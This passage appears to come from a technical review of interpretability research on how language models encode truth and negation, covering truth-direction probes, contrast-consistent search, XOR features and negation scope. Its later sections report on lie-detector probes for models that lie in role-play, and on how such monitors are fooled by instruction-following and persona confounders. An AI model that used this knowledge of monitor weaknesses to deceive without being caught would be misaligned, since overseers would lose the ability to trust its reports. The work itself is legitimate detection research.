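Here τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity, so it already includes anything that "not" adds equally to all negated statements. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but its sense is reversed under negation, so that it points towards the false ones.

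| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The data covered six topics: city locations, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries, and assorted scientific facts. Bürger and colleagues recorded the activations of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, where true and false statements differed most relative to the spread within each group. They then used ordinary least squares to estimate t_G and t_P in the equation.

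Along t_G, true and false statements of both polarities separated with an AUROC of 0.98. To test whether the directions were tied to particular subjects, the researchers left out one topic at a time and tested on it. The AUROC along t_G remained close to 1 for both polarities. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, which means the order of true and false statements was reversed.

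The researchers found a similar two-dimensional structure in the base version of LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-27B. In LLaMA3-8B, the two main directions explained only about 10 per cent of the variance in the raw activations, though they explained over 60 per cent after the researchers averaged out everything unrelated to truth.

A classifier also needs a cut-off, and the best cut-off differs slightly between affirmative and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues therefore trained another direction to detect polarity and used it with t_G to classify each statement. This method was 93.9 per cent accurate on topics left out of training. Plain logistic regression reached 94.6 per cent on the same mixture of affirmative and negated data, and the mass-mean probe reached 92.2. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no truth labels, reached 84.8. The methods that use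 labels scored so similarly that their success with negation probably comes more from training on both polarities than from using two directions.

Many of the remaining errors came from the cut-off. The probe misclassified about 200 statements about cities, all of them false, even though t_G perfectly separated true from false statements in that set. For statements about inventors, however, t_G itself did not separate true from false accurately.

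The classifier was trained on English sentences alone, but it also worked on German translations, both affirmative and negated, with accuracy only a few percentage points lower. So t_G does not depend on the English word "not". When the researchers removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction it found did not carry over to other topics. The model evidently also has topic-specific cues, which a probe can rely on when it is trained and tested on one topic.

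### What the polarity-sensitive direction carries

The quantity that multiplies t_P has a simple interpretation, which Bürger and colleagues do not give and which is an inference from their equation. Let c be the truth value of the sentence without its "not", again written as +1 or −1. Negation reverses c and an affirmative sentence leaves it unchanged, so τ = c·p. Then τ·p = c·p², and since p² is always 1, τ·p = c. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same value of τ·p because they share the core claim that Paris is in France. The equation becomes

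activation ≈ μ + c·p·t_G + c·t_P

On this reading, t_P carries the input to negation and t_G carries the output. The output, c·p, is the truth function for "not" written as a product. Adding a code for c to a code for p cannot produce this product, for the same reason that the formula with one bend needed a ReLU. If the equation holds at layer 12, some non-linear step at or before that layer has combined the claim with the "not".

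The data could also be explained by t_P representing "close association", the sense in which "Beijing" and "China" go together. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent this first. Adding "not" does not change the association, so in these datasets it would be high whenever the core claim is true and low whenever it is false. A sentence like "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would distinguish the two interpretations, because the association is strong but the claim is false.

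One result from Bürger and colleagues seems to favour association. True and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along t_G but not along t_P. These sentences contain no negation, so they should also have separated along t_P if it carried the truth of the core claim in general. An association between words would explain why they did not, since fifty-one and sixty-seven are no more closely associated when the comparison is true than when it is false. Bürger and colleagues instead propose that the model sometimes treats a statement as neither affirmative nor negated. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

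Even under the association reading, the network would still need something like negation. To get from association to t_G, it would have to keep the value in affirmative sentences and reverse it in negated ones, which is the right function applied to a rough substitute for truth. For statements about cities, it could not do this by swapping a word for its stock opposite, because "in Japan" has none.

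A probe's success on unseen topics shows that the results of negation about animals and about chemistry lie along a shared direction. It is weaker evidence that a single mechanism produces them, because several mechanisms, each limited to some subjects, could all write their results along that direction, and the probe would generalise just as well. Davies's nutrient example illustrates the same possibility for speakers.

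### Why some probes give the wrong answer consistently

If a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, p = +1 throughout, so the equation predicts that true statements average μ + t_G + t_P and false ones average μ − t_G − t_P. A mass-mean probe takes the difference, 2(t_G + t_P), so its direction is t_G + t_P. This training data can't be used to separate t_G from t_P.

A true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P relative to its mean. The probe's score is the dot product of that position with its own direction:

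(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The cross terms cancel whatever the angle between the two vectors, so whether the probe works on negated statements depends only on which vector is longer. The table gives three examples in which t_G and t_P are at right angles. It omits false statements, which get the same scores as true ones with the sign reversed.

| Squared length of t_G | Squared length of t_P | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated | AUROC on negated statements |
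|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The last column assumes that activations follow the equation exactly. Real activations scatter around the predicted positions, so intermediate values are also possible. The probe separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly in all three cases, so its accuracy on affirmative statements does not predict its accuracy on negated ones.

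The same arithmetic explains why adding negations to the training data helps. If half of the true statements and half of the false ones are negated, the t_P terms cancel in both averages. The mass-mean direction is then 2t_G, and the probe gives true statements the same score whether or not they are negated. The model itself does not need to change, because the added negations only determine which of two available directions the probe uses.

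Levinstein and Herrmann's result is therefore compatible with a model that represents truth for both affirmative and negated statements. It shows that affirmative training data is not enough to identify that representation unless t_G is much longer than the other vector.

### Changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues examined each model at one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate linear probe at every layer, and their results are a good test of the algebra. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained each probe, a logistic regression, on a set of 1,594 affirmative statements about cities and tested it on that set and an equally large set of negated statements.

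From layer 4 onwards, the probe separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, however, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements transferred well to negated ones.

The researchers also estimated t_G and t_P at each layer and measured how much of the truth-related variance each explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, they explained equal shares, about 0.33 each. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was declining.

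If the two directions are roughly at right angles and the data are balanced, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths in the algebra. At layer 7, a true affirmative statement should then score about 0.48 on a common scale and a true negated one about 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28, which matches the inversion seen in the probes. At layer 12, the predicted score for negated statements is zero. This is consistent with Bürger and colleagues' finding that, at the same layer of LLaMA3-8B, the direction learned from affirmative statements did not accurately separate true negated statements from false ones. Once t_G is longer than the other direction, the score turns positive and the probe transfers. The match is approximate because both models' activations contain truth-related variance that neither direction explains, but the predicted sign is correct at every stage.

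Marks and Tegmark had already seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B by plotting activations in two dimensions. In early layers, the line from false to true for affirmative statements about cities pointed the opposite way from the line for negated statements. The lines were at right angles around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. The equation was fitted to one layer of a different model, but it also describes these changes. It gives the affirmative line as t_G + t_P and the negated line as t_G − t_P, so their dot product is again |t_G|² − |t_P|². The lines should therefore point in opposing directions when t_P is longer, lie at right angles when the lengths are equal, and converge when t_G is longer.

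Poulis and colleagues call t_P the polarity direction and conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. This wording can mislead, because the early probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. A probe that detected only whether a sentence contains "not" would give all affirmative statements the same score. The early layers must therefore contain something about the claim itself, either its truth or the association between its words, but they have not yet combined it with the "not", or have done so only weakly.

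We would expect that order from a network that evaluates the core claim first and applies negation afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the network works this way. The probe reads only the final token, and t_G may grow because later layers compute more of the negated truth value or because they amplify what is already there. The fall in t_P also doesn't show that the network uses the core value as an input. A more direct test would be to remove the core value from an early layer and check whether t_G still forms later.

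Poulis and colleagues also conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues had selected layer 12 because true and false statements separated best there, and the two directions turned out to be equally strong at that layer. A researcher would find mostly t_P at layer 7 and mostly t_G at a late layer.

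Even in late layers, t_G does not seem to encode the truth of every claim. Probes trained on single facts about cities transferred poorly to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the counting statements themselves reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction. A truth function for "not" should work on any claim that is true or false, but researchers have established t_G mainly for facts that a model can recall directly, and the counting experiments did not include negated statements.

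The direction also depends on what the prompt asks for. In most of these experiments, the model only reads a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the probe directions for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and" became almost perpendicular to those learned from the bare statements. Different wordings of the instruction gave directions similar to one another. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length also changed the direction, but less. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore miss the state that matters when the model has to answer.

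### Differences between models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, offer another explanation for Levinstein and Herrmann's result. They attribute it more to the model than to the probe, arguing that weaker models do not represent truth consistently across negation. They tested eight models from the Llama family on the six topics from Bürger and colleagues, training four kinds of probe on each topic's affirmative statements and testing them on the negated versions. One kind was the type of network that Azaria and Mitchell had used, and the others were linear.

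| Models | Topics on which the probes generalised to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In Llama-2-13B-Chat and larger models, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well. Where a linear probe failed to transfer, a more flexible one also failed. This is expected from the algebra, because even a flexible probe can't separate t_G from t_P if they can't be told apart in the training data.

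The researchers also tested whether a probe could produce a truth direction by itself. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the four probes on its activations for statements about animals. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained model, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training. However, this control used only affirmative statements about animals, with training and test data from the same set, so it did not test transfer to negation.

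The trend across models is less firm than it looks in the table. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe that barely beat chance scored the same as one that separated the statements perfectly. AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.02 would likewise both count as failures, although 0.02 would mean that the probe almost always ranked false statements above true ones. When t_G and t_P are about equally long, small differences between topics should put some topics on each side of 0.5. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions equally long in the instruction-tuned version, so success on four of six topics is unsurprising.

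They also tested each model at only one layer, about a third to two-fifths of the way through. If t_G overtakes t_P earlier in the larger models, those models would do better at that depth even if the smaller ones caught up later. Poulis and colleagues report strong transfer between simple and negated facts in all four of their models, the smallest of which, Gemma-2-2b-it, has about 2 billion parameters. Models therefore probably don't need tens of billions of parameters to represent truth consistently across negation. But Gemma-2-2b-it is newer than Llama-2-7B, so Bao and colleagues could still be right that general capability matters. Running their test on Llama-2-7B at every layer would help show whether the choice of layer or the model's capability explains its results.

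### Moving answers along several directions

Neither Bao and colleagues nor Bürger and colleagues intervened on the models, so their results do not show that answers depend on the directions they found. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) intervened to test whether more than one direction could control a model's judgements of truth. They gave five models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families short factual statements and restricted the reply to "Yes" or "No". They then searched for sets of up to five mutually perpendicular vectors. Adding a vector had to turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements, removing it from the activations had to turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones, and the vector had to leave replies to unrelated instructions nearly unchanged.

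The cone in their title is the set of all combinations of these vectors with non-negative weights. The researchers drew 64 random combinations from each cone and measured how often removing one made a correct answer wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B the rate was 100 per cent for cones with one to five dimensions, and in Gemma-2-9B it was still 97.3 per cent at five. In smaller models the rate fell at fewer dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B it was 100 per cent with two dimensions, 53.7 per cent with three and 27.1 per cent with five. The most effective directions came from layers between 60 and 75 per cent of the way through a model, later than those Bürger and colleagues probed.

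Most of these vectors were nearly perpendicular to the mass-mean direction, so moving along a single truth direction is not the only way to change a model's answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra vectors correspond to related factors such as certainty or domain-specific features, but have not identified what any of them represents.

The study adds little about negation because its three datasets (cities, chemical symbols and animals) contain only affirmative statements. For such statements, the equation of Bürger and colleagues leaves only the sum t_G + t_P, and pushing activations along either vector would move them towards the true statements. That alone is a reason to expect at least two directions to work. A vector that favoured the answer "Yes" would also meet the first two requirements, whether or not it represented truth.

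Negated statements could help show whether a vector represents the truth of the core claim, the truth of the whole sentence, or a preference for "Yes". For example, a model could be asked whether "Paris is not in France" is true, with the vector added before the network combines the claim with the "not". If the vector represents the truth of the core claim, the model should still correctly answer "No", because the core claim is already true. If it represents the truth of the whole sentence or a preference for "Yes", the answer should flip. Asking whether the statement is false would then distinguish these last two, because "Yes" would now mean false. Neither Marks and Tegmark nor Yu and colleagues report an intervention on a negated statement.

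## Searching for truth by its consistency under negation

Most truth probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false, which limits them to questions people can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It relies on the law of classical logic that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true. If a network represents truth, some direction in its activations should obey this law, and the researchers expected few other features to do so.

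### How the search works

The method writes out each yes-no question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The original pairs don't use the word "not". For film reviews, the two answers were "positive" and "negative". These are contraries, since a lukewarm review may be neither, but the method assumes that one of them is right. Later users, including Marks and Tegmark, instead paired each sentence with a version negated by "not", which is closer to a test of negation.

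The two texts in a pair differ in their last word and in whether they are true. A probe could satisfy the law by detecting the last word alone, giving 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from each "No" text. A linear probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

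[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term measures consistency and is 0 when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would meet that condition without distinguishing true statements from false ones, so the second term measures confidence. It is 0 only if at least one of the probabilities is 0. Burns and colleagues note that one can also read this term as the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false.

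| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The top row is a good pair if the answer is "yes". The next two rows are degenerate, and each satisfies one term but fails the other. The bottom row has the same loss as the top one, so the loss cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They point out that conjunctions could in principle show which kind of probe it is without labelled data, because "and", unlike negation, does not treat the two truth values symmetrically. A conjunction of one true and one false claim is false, so whichever answer the probe gives for such conjunctions must mean "false".

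They tested the method on ten datasets and six older models, including T5 and GPT-J. They left one model out of the averages because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, the probe was 71.2 per cent accurate on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall. The probe was evidently detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

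### Why other features satisfy the loss

A probe that is consistent under negation need not track truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe achieves the lowest possible loss by tracking that property.

The proof is short, and an example with film reviews shows how it works. Let *h* be 1 if a review contains the word "camera" and 0 if it doesn't. Both texts in a pair contain the same review, so *h* is the same for both. A probe could then return *h* for the text ending in "positive" and 1 − *h* for the text ending in "negative".

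| Review | *p*(positive) | *p*(negative) | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "camera" | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min(1, 0)² = 0 |
| Does not contain it | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min(0, 1)² = 0 |

The loss is 0 for every review, and the probe classifies a review as positive exactly when it mentions a camera. The calculation requires only that *h* be either 0 or 1, so it works for any other binary property.

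The camera probe reverses its output when the final word changes, just as a truth function for negation reverses its input, but the probe reverses the wrong input. The loss requires a reversal but does not constrain what the probe reverses.

A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 and 0.3 to the two texts in a pair. Replacing these with 0.2 and 0.7 reverses the classification but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The confidence term changes from 0.09 to 0.04, because it rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a flaw and correct it by adding 1 − *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no) to the minimum, which makes the term 0.04 in both cases. With that correction, one can reverse the classification of any selection of questions without changing the total loss. So for every probe and every way of classifying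 the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that classifies them that way.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe may be unable to compute *h* from the activations, and even if it can, training may be more likely to find a probe for truth. Only experiments can show which feature the search finds.

### Planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They ran contrast-consistent search on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, from 50 random starting points. They also tried two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering. Without the added words, all three methods classified the reviews' sentiment well. With the added words, their accuracy on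 sentiment dropped to chance, 50 per cent. The two standard methods mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some of them perfectly. Logistic regression trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations contained the sentiment but the unsupervised methods found a more prominent feature.

Because real datasets are unlikely to contain anything as crude as "Banana" and "Shed", a more realistic version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" to the prompt. Alice's opinion was again assigned at random, and the methods predicted it instead of the sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was more resistant, and the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similarly clear result. They caution that the probes may have tracked only whether "positive" or "negative" appears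 twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the final answer, which would produce the same results.

In another experiment, the prompt showed a character named Alice classifying texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then predicted the wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

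Principal component analysis does not require a claim and its denial to get opposite values, yet its predictions agreed with those of contrast-consistent search more often than the two methods' accuracies would suggest. The results of contrast-consistent search may therefore depend mostly on the pairs themselves and little on the requirement of opposite values. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, the last word, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

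Without planted distractors, the method can do fairly well on average. Bürger and colleagues trained it on LLaMA3-8B using statements paired with their "not" versions. Such pairs help in one respect, because t_P gives both members of a pair the same score and the loss therefore penalises it. Accuracy on unseen topics averaged 84.8 per cent over 20 runs, each on a different sample of the training data, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The methods with labels varied by less than one point. When the task was to detect lies the model had told in role-play, contrast-consistent search averaged 73 per cent with a standard deviation of 12 points, while Bürger and colleagues' own method reached 93.8 per cent. This kind of instability might be expected when many different features can satisfy the loss, although difficulties in fitting the probe could also contribute.

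### Exclusive-or features

The "Banana" result puzzled Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*. A linear probe that follows the planted word and still gives opposite values to the two texts in a pair needs the exclusive-or (XOR) of the word and the final answer. The XOR of two things is true when exactly one of them is true. A linear probe can't compute it from the two separate features, so the model must already have combined them. Marks could see no reason for a model to do that with "Banana" and "positive". Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested that models often combine features this way anyway.

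Marks tried to prove him wrong and reported the results in a 2024 forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. He took affirmative and negated statements about cities, put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14. The probes detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although this has no obvious use to the model. Other arbitrary combinations gave the same result. When he shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but did no better than 75 per cent on the combination. A linear probe can reach that figure by computing "or", which differs from exclusive-or in only one case out of four, so the drop shows that training had produced the combined feature.

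The finding matters for negation because the truth of a simple statement is itself an exclusive-or. The statement is true if it contains "not" or its core claim is true, but not both. "Paris is not in Japan" is true because it contains "not" and its core claim, that Paris is in Japan, is false. If a linear probe can find many different exclusive-ors in a model, finding this one does not show that the model has a procedure for "not".

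In reply to the post, Shah suggested that a model might capture the effect of "not" by combining it with other features, and that it might do this routinely but use only some of the results. Another commenter said the model may need no separate computation. If "not" slightly but systematically changes how the model encodes "Alice", a probe can pick up the difference. The effect may also be less general than Marks's results suggest. One commenter tried a similar experiment on another model with product reviews and got no further than 75 per cent, the level that "or" alone would give, though this result was preliminary and the material was different.

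Marks's data give some reason to treat negation differently from the arbitrary combinations. A truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, whereas one trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones. If the exclusive-or of truth and "Alice" were as strong in the activations as truth, the first probe should have fallen to chance on the "Bob" statements, as a probe trained on affirmative statements does on negated ones when t_G and t_P are equally long. The combination of truth with "Alice" must therefore be weak, while the combination with "not" is strong enough to interfere with transfer. This makes the negation pattern less likely to be a mere by-product, but even a strong feature may play no part in producing the model's answers.

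### What probes trained with labels pick up

Labels do not solve the distractor problem, because other properties may correlate with truth throughout the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests in which one such property conflicts with truth.

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model finds a false answer more probable than a true one.
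- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

The tests on Llama 3.3 70B used probes from earlier work and one new probe. Three of the probes were trained on simple facts and their negations, and the table gives the AUROC for each.

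| Training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and negations, as bare statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts and negations, in a chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts, negations and forced wrong answers, in a chat format | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both probes trained only on facts and negations passed the likelihood test. This may be because negation reverses the link between truth and probability, as it does in Marks and Tegmark's data. But training on negated statements does not help a probe separate truth from compliance, and the same probes almost always ranked a wrong answer that followed instructions above a right answer that did not.

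The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. They acknowledge that its success on compliance is unsurprising, because its training data included questions where the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. They expect other confounders remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when the researchers had the model play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and inserted both true and false answers into that role. Context can also change what a probe has to detect. They cite evidence that representations of truth are sensitive to context (Schouten et al., 2025) and can drift a long way during a conversation (Lampinen et al., 2026).

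Many of these rival properties obey the same law as truth. For example, exactly one of "(13)" and "[11]" follows the instruction, and exactly one of "positive" and "negative" matches Alice's opinion. The law rules out any direction that gives a claim and its negation the same value, but a direction that obeys the law may represent one of these other properties instead of truth.

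## Which words a negation governs

Nearly all the negated sentences discussed so far contain only one claim that "not" could deny. "The man who did not smile paid the bill" contains two. Someone who says it denies that the man smiled, but not that he paid. Linguists call a word such as "not" the cue of a negation, and the words it governs its scope. Here the scope is only the rest of the relative clause, "who did smile". If S stands for "he smiled" and P for "he paid", the sentence amounts to ¬S ∧ P. "The man who smiled did not pay the bill" has almost the same words but amounts to S ∧ ¬P.

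Applying any rule for "not" requires this parse first. The formula for the truth function set *n* to 1 whenever a sentence contained "not". If the man didn't smile and did pay, the sentence is true, but *a* (the truth of the main claim) and *n* are both 1, so the formula returns 0, or false. It works only if *n* records whether "not" governs the main claim. The rules of proof also require the parse. A reasoner who attached "not" to "paid" would use ¬E to derive an absurdity from the sentence and "he paid the bill", although the two are compatible.

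Counting words from "not" is not enough to find its scope. In "The man who did not smile paid", "not" governs "smile" but not "paid", because a clause boundary separates the two verbs. Even clause structure doesn't always determine the scope. "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there" can mean that Bob's presence kept Kim away, or that Kim went for some other reason.

Research on scope inside networks addresses three separate claims: that an attention head attends to the negation cue from words in the cue's scope, that a probe can read from a word's activation whether the word is in scope, and that the network uses the scope, so that its output depends on which words "not" governs. The third claim is the most important for logical rules, and neither of the first two establishes it. For example, a head can attend to "not" without copying any information that later layers use.

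### Attention to the cue

In *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, Zhao and Bethard (2020) studied BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. These models learn by filling in masked words, and their attention heads can attend to both earlier and later words. "Who" can therefore attend to "not" in the example about the bill, which would be impossible in a GPT-style model.

Zhao and Bethard treated each attention head as a classifier that places a word in scope if the word's largest attention weight is on the cue. They compared these classifications with human annotations of Sherlock Holmes stories. Precision is the share of words placed in scope that belong there, and recall is the share of in-scope words that the head correctly places there. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

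Suppose that in the example only "smile" and "paid" give their largest weight to "not". Only "smile" is in scope, so precision is 50 per cent. The scope has three words ("who", "did" and "smile"), so recall is 33 per cent and F1 is 40 per cent. A head that always attended to the previous word would pick out "smile" alone, for a higher F1 of 50 per cent. Some BERT heads attend to a fixed position in this way, so Zhao and Bethard included fixed offsets of up to three words as a baseline. The table gives the results, in per cent, for BERT-base, which has 144 heads.

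| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word is in scope | 34.0 | 100.0 | 50.7 |
| Best fixed offset (previous word) | 83.5 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
| Average head | 49.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Best head (layer 8, head 4) | 76.2 | 41.5 | 53.8 |

The best head scores far above the fixed offset, and a regression showed that scope explained its attention much better than distance from the cue did. The same head also scored best on a corpus of product and film reviews, so its score isn't just the result of picking the highest of 144 heads by chance. But it beats the rule that puts every word in scope by only three points, and the best heads in the other three models score below that rule, with F1 between 31.1 and 41.0. Zhao and Bethard consider the rule unrealistic because a network isn't given the cue's position, but their own measure also uses that position.

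They then tested whether the pattern becomes stronger when a model has to identify scope. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 662 annotated negations, with the cue in braces, to label each piece of a word as inside or outside the scope. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies to predict the same two labels assigned arbitrarily to each vocabulary item, which the models could only memorise. They repeated each run ten times.

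In BERT-base, the best head's F1 rose to 67.7 after training on scope, compared with 53.1 after the control task. The table shows the average over all heads.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the control task | After the scope task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |

Only the two base models improved significantly more than their controls, but all four models learned the scope task well, with whole-model F1 above 92. So the large models must be able to identify scope without strengthening this attention pattern more than a meaningless task does. Zhao and Bethard suggest that words might instead attend to one another in a tree that eventually leads to the cue. For example, "who" might attend to "smile", and "smile" to "not".

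The weights also leave out what a head copies from the cue, and Zhao and Bethard did not switch any heads off. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason not to infer from attention that a model uses the cue. It examined cases where a model translating between English and Chinese dropped the negation. Attention to the cue predicted these errors poorly. The correlation between attention weight and whether the model translated the cue was at most 0.23, and correctly translated cues received weights anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68. A measure that traces attention through all the layers did no better.

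### Traces of "not" in other words

A probe can test whether words inside a negation's scope carry more information about the cue than words outside it, however that information reached them. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, trained probes on BERT and RoBERTa to predict from one word's activation whether "not" occurred elsewhere in the sentence. They chose the word at random, excluding "not" itself and auxiliaries such as "did". The probes were right 72.1 to 76.6 per cent of the time on balanced data.

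Words in scope also tend to be close to the negation word, so a raw comparison would not separate the effect of scope from that of distance. The researchers therefore compared words at the same distance from the negation word. In "I see I don't know anyone here, I must leave", the second "I" and "know anyone here" are in scope, while "I see" and "I must leave" are not. Across many such sentences, accuracy was 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points higher for words in scope, depending on the model. Accuracy also fell steadily with distance.

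In a second experiment, the researchers tested a grammatical effect of negation. "Sam didn't find any books" is fine, but "Sam found any books" is not, because this use of "any" needs a word such as "not" to license it. "Any" must also be in the right place, since "Any book was not found by Sam" is ungrammatical even though the verb is negated. The researchers masked words such as "any" and "some" and trained probes to predict, from another word's activation, which kind of word belonged in the gap.

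On sentences where "not" licensed "any", accuracy was higher for words inside the negation's scope than for words outside it, by 8.7 points in RoBERTa-large and 7.4 in BERT-base, but by only 3.1 in BERT-large and 1.4 in RoBERTa-base. Words in the part of the scope before "not" also showed this advantage, although "not" doesn't license "any" there. The advantage therefore matched the clause more closely than the rule for where "any" can appear.

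Kletz and colleagues then targeted four ordinary words instead of "not" and compared activations from inside each word's clause with activations from outside it. They used only RoBERTa-large.

| Word to detect | Advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| not (inside scope, compared with outside) | 2.6 |
| often | 5.5 |
| house | 4.7 |
| wrote | 3.3 |
| big | 1.1 |

The comparison isn't exact, because scope and clause, as the researchers defined them, differ slightly. Still, three of the four ordinary words showed a larger effect than "not". Kletz and colleagues conclude that the apparent knowledge of scope may simply be knowledge of clause boundaries.

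The information could still be useful for negation. A network that tracked clauses could correctly apply "not" to "smile" rather than "paid". It would need more than clause boundaries to distinguish the two readings of the sentence about Kim and Bob, because the boundaries are the same in both.

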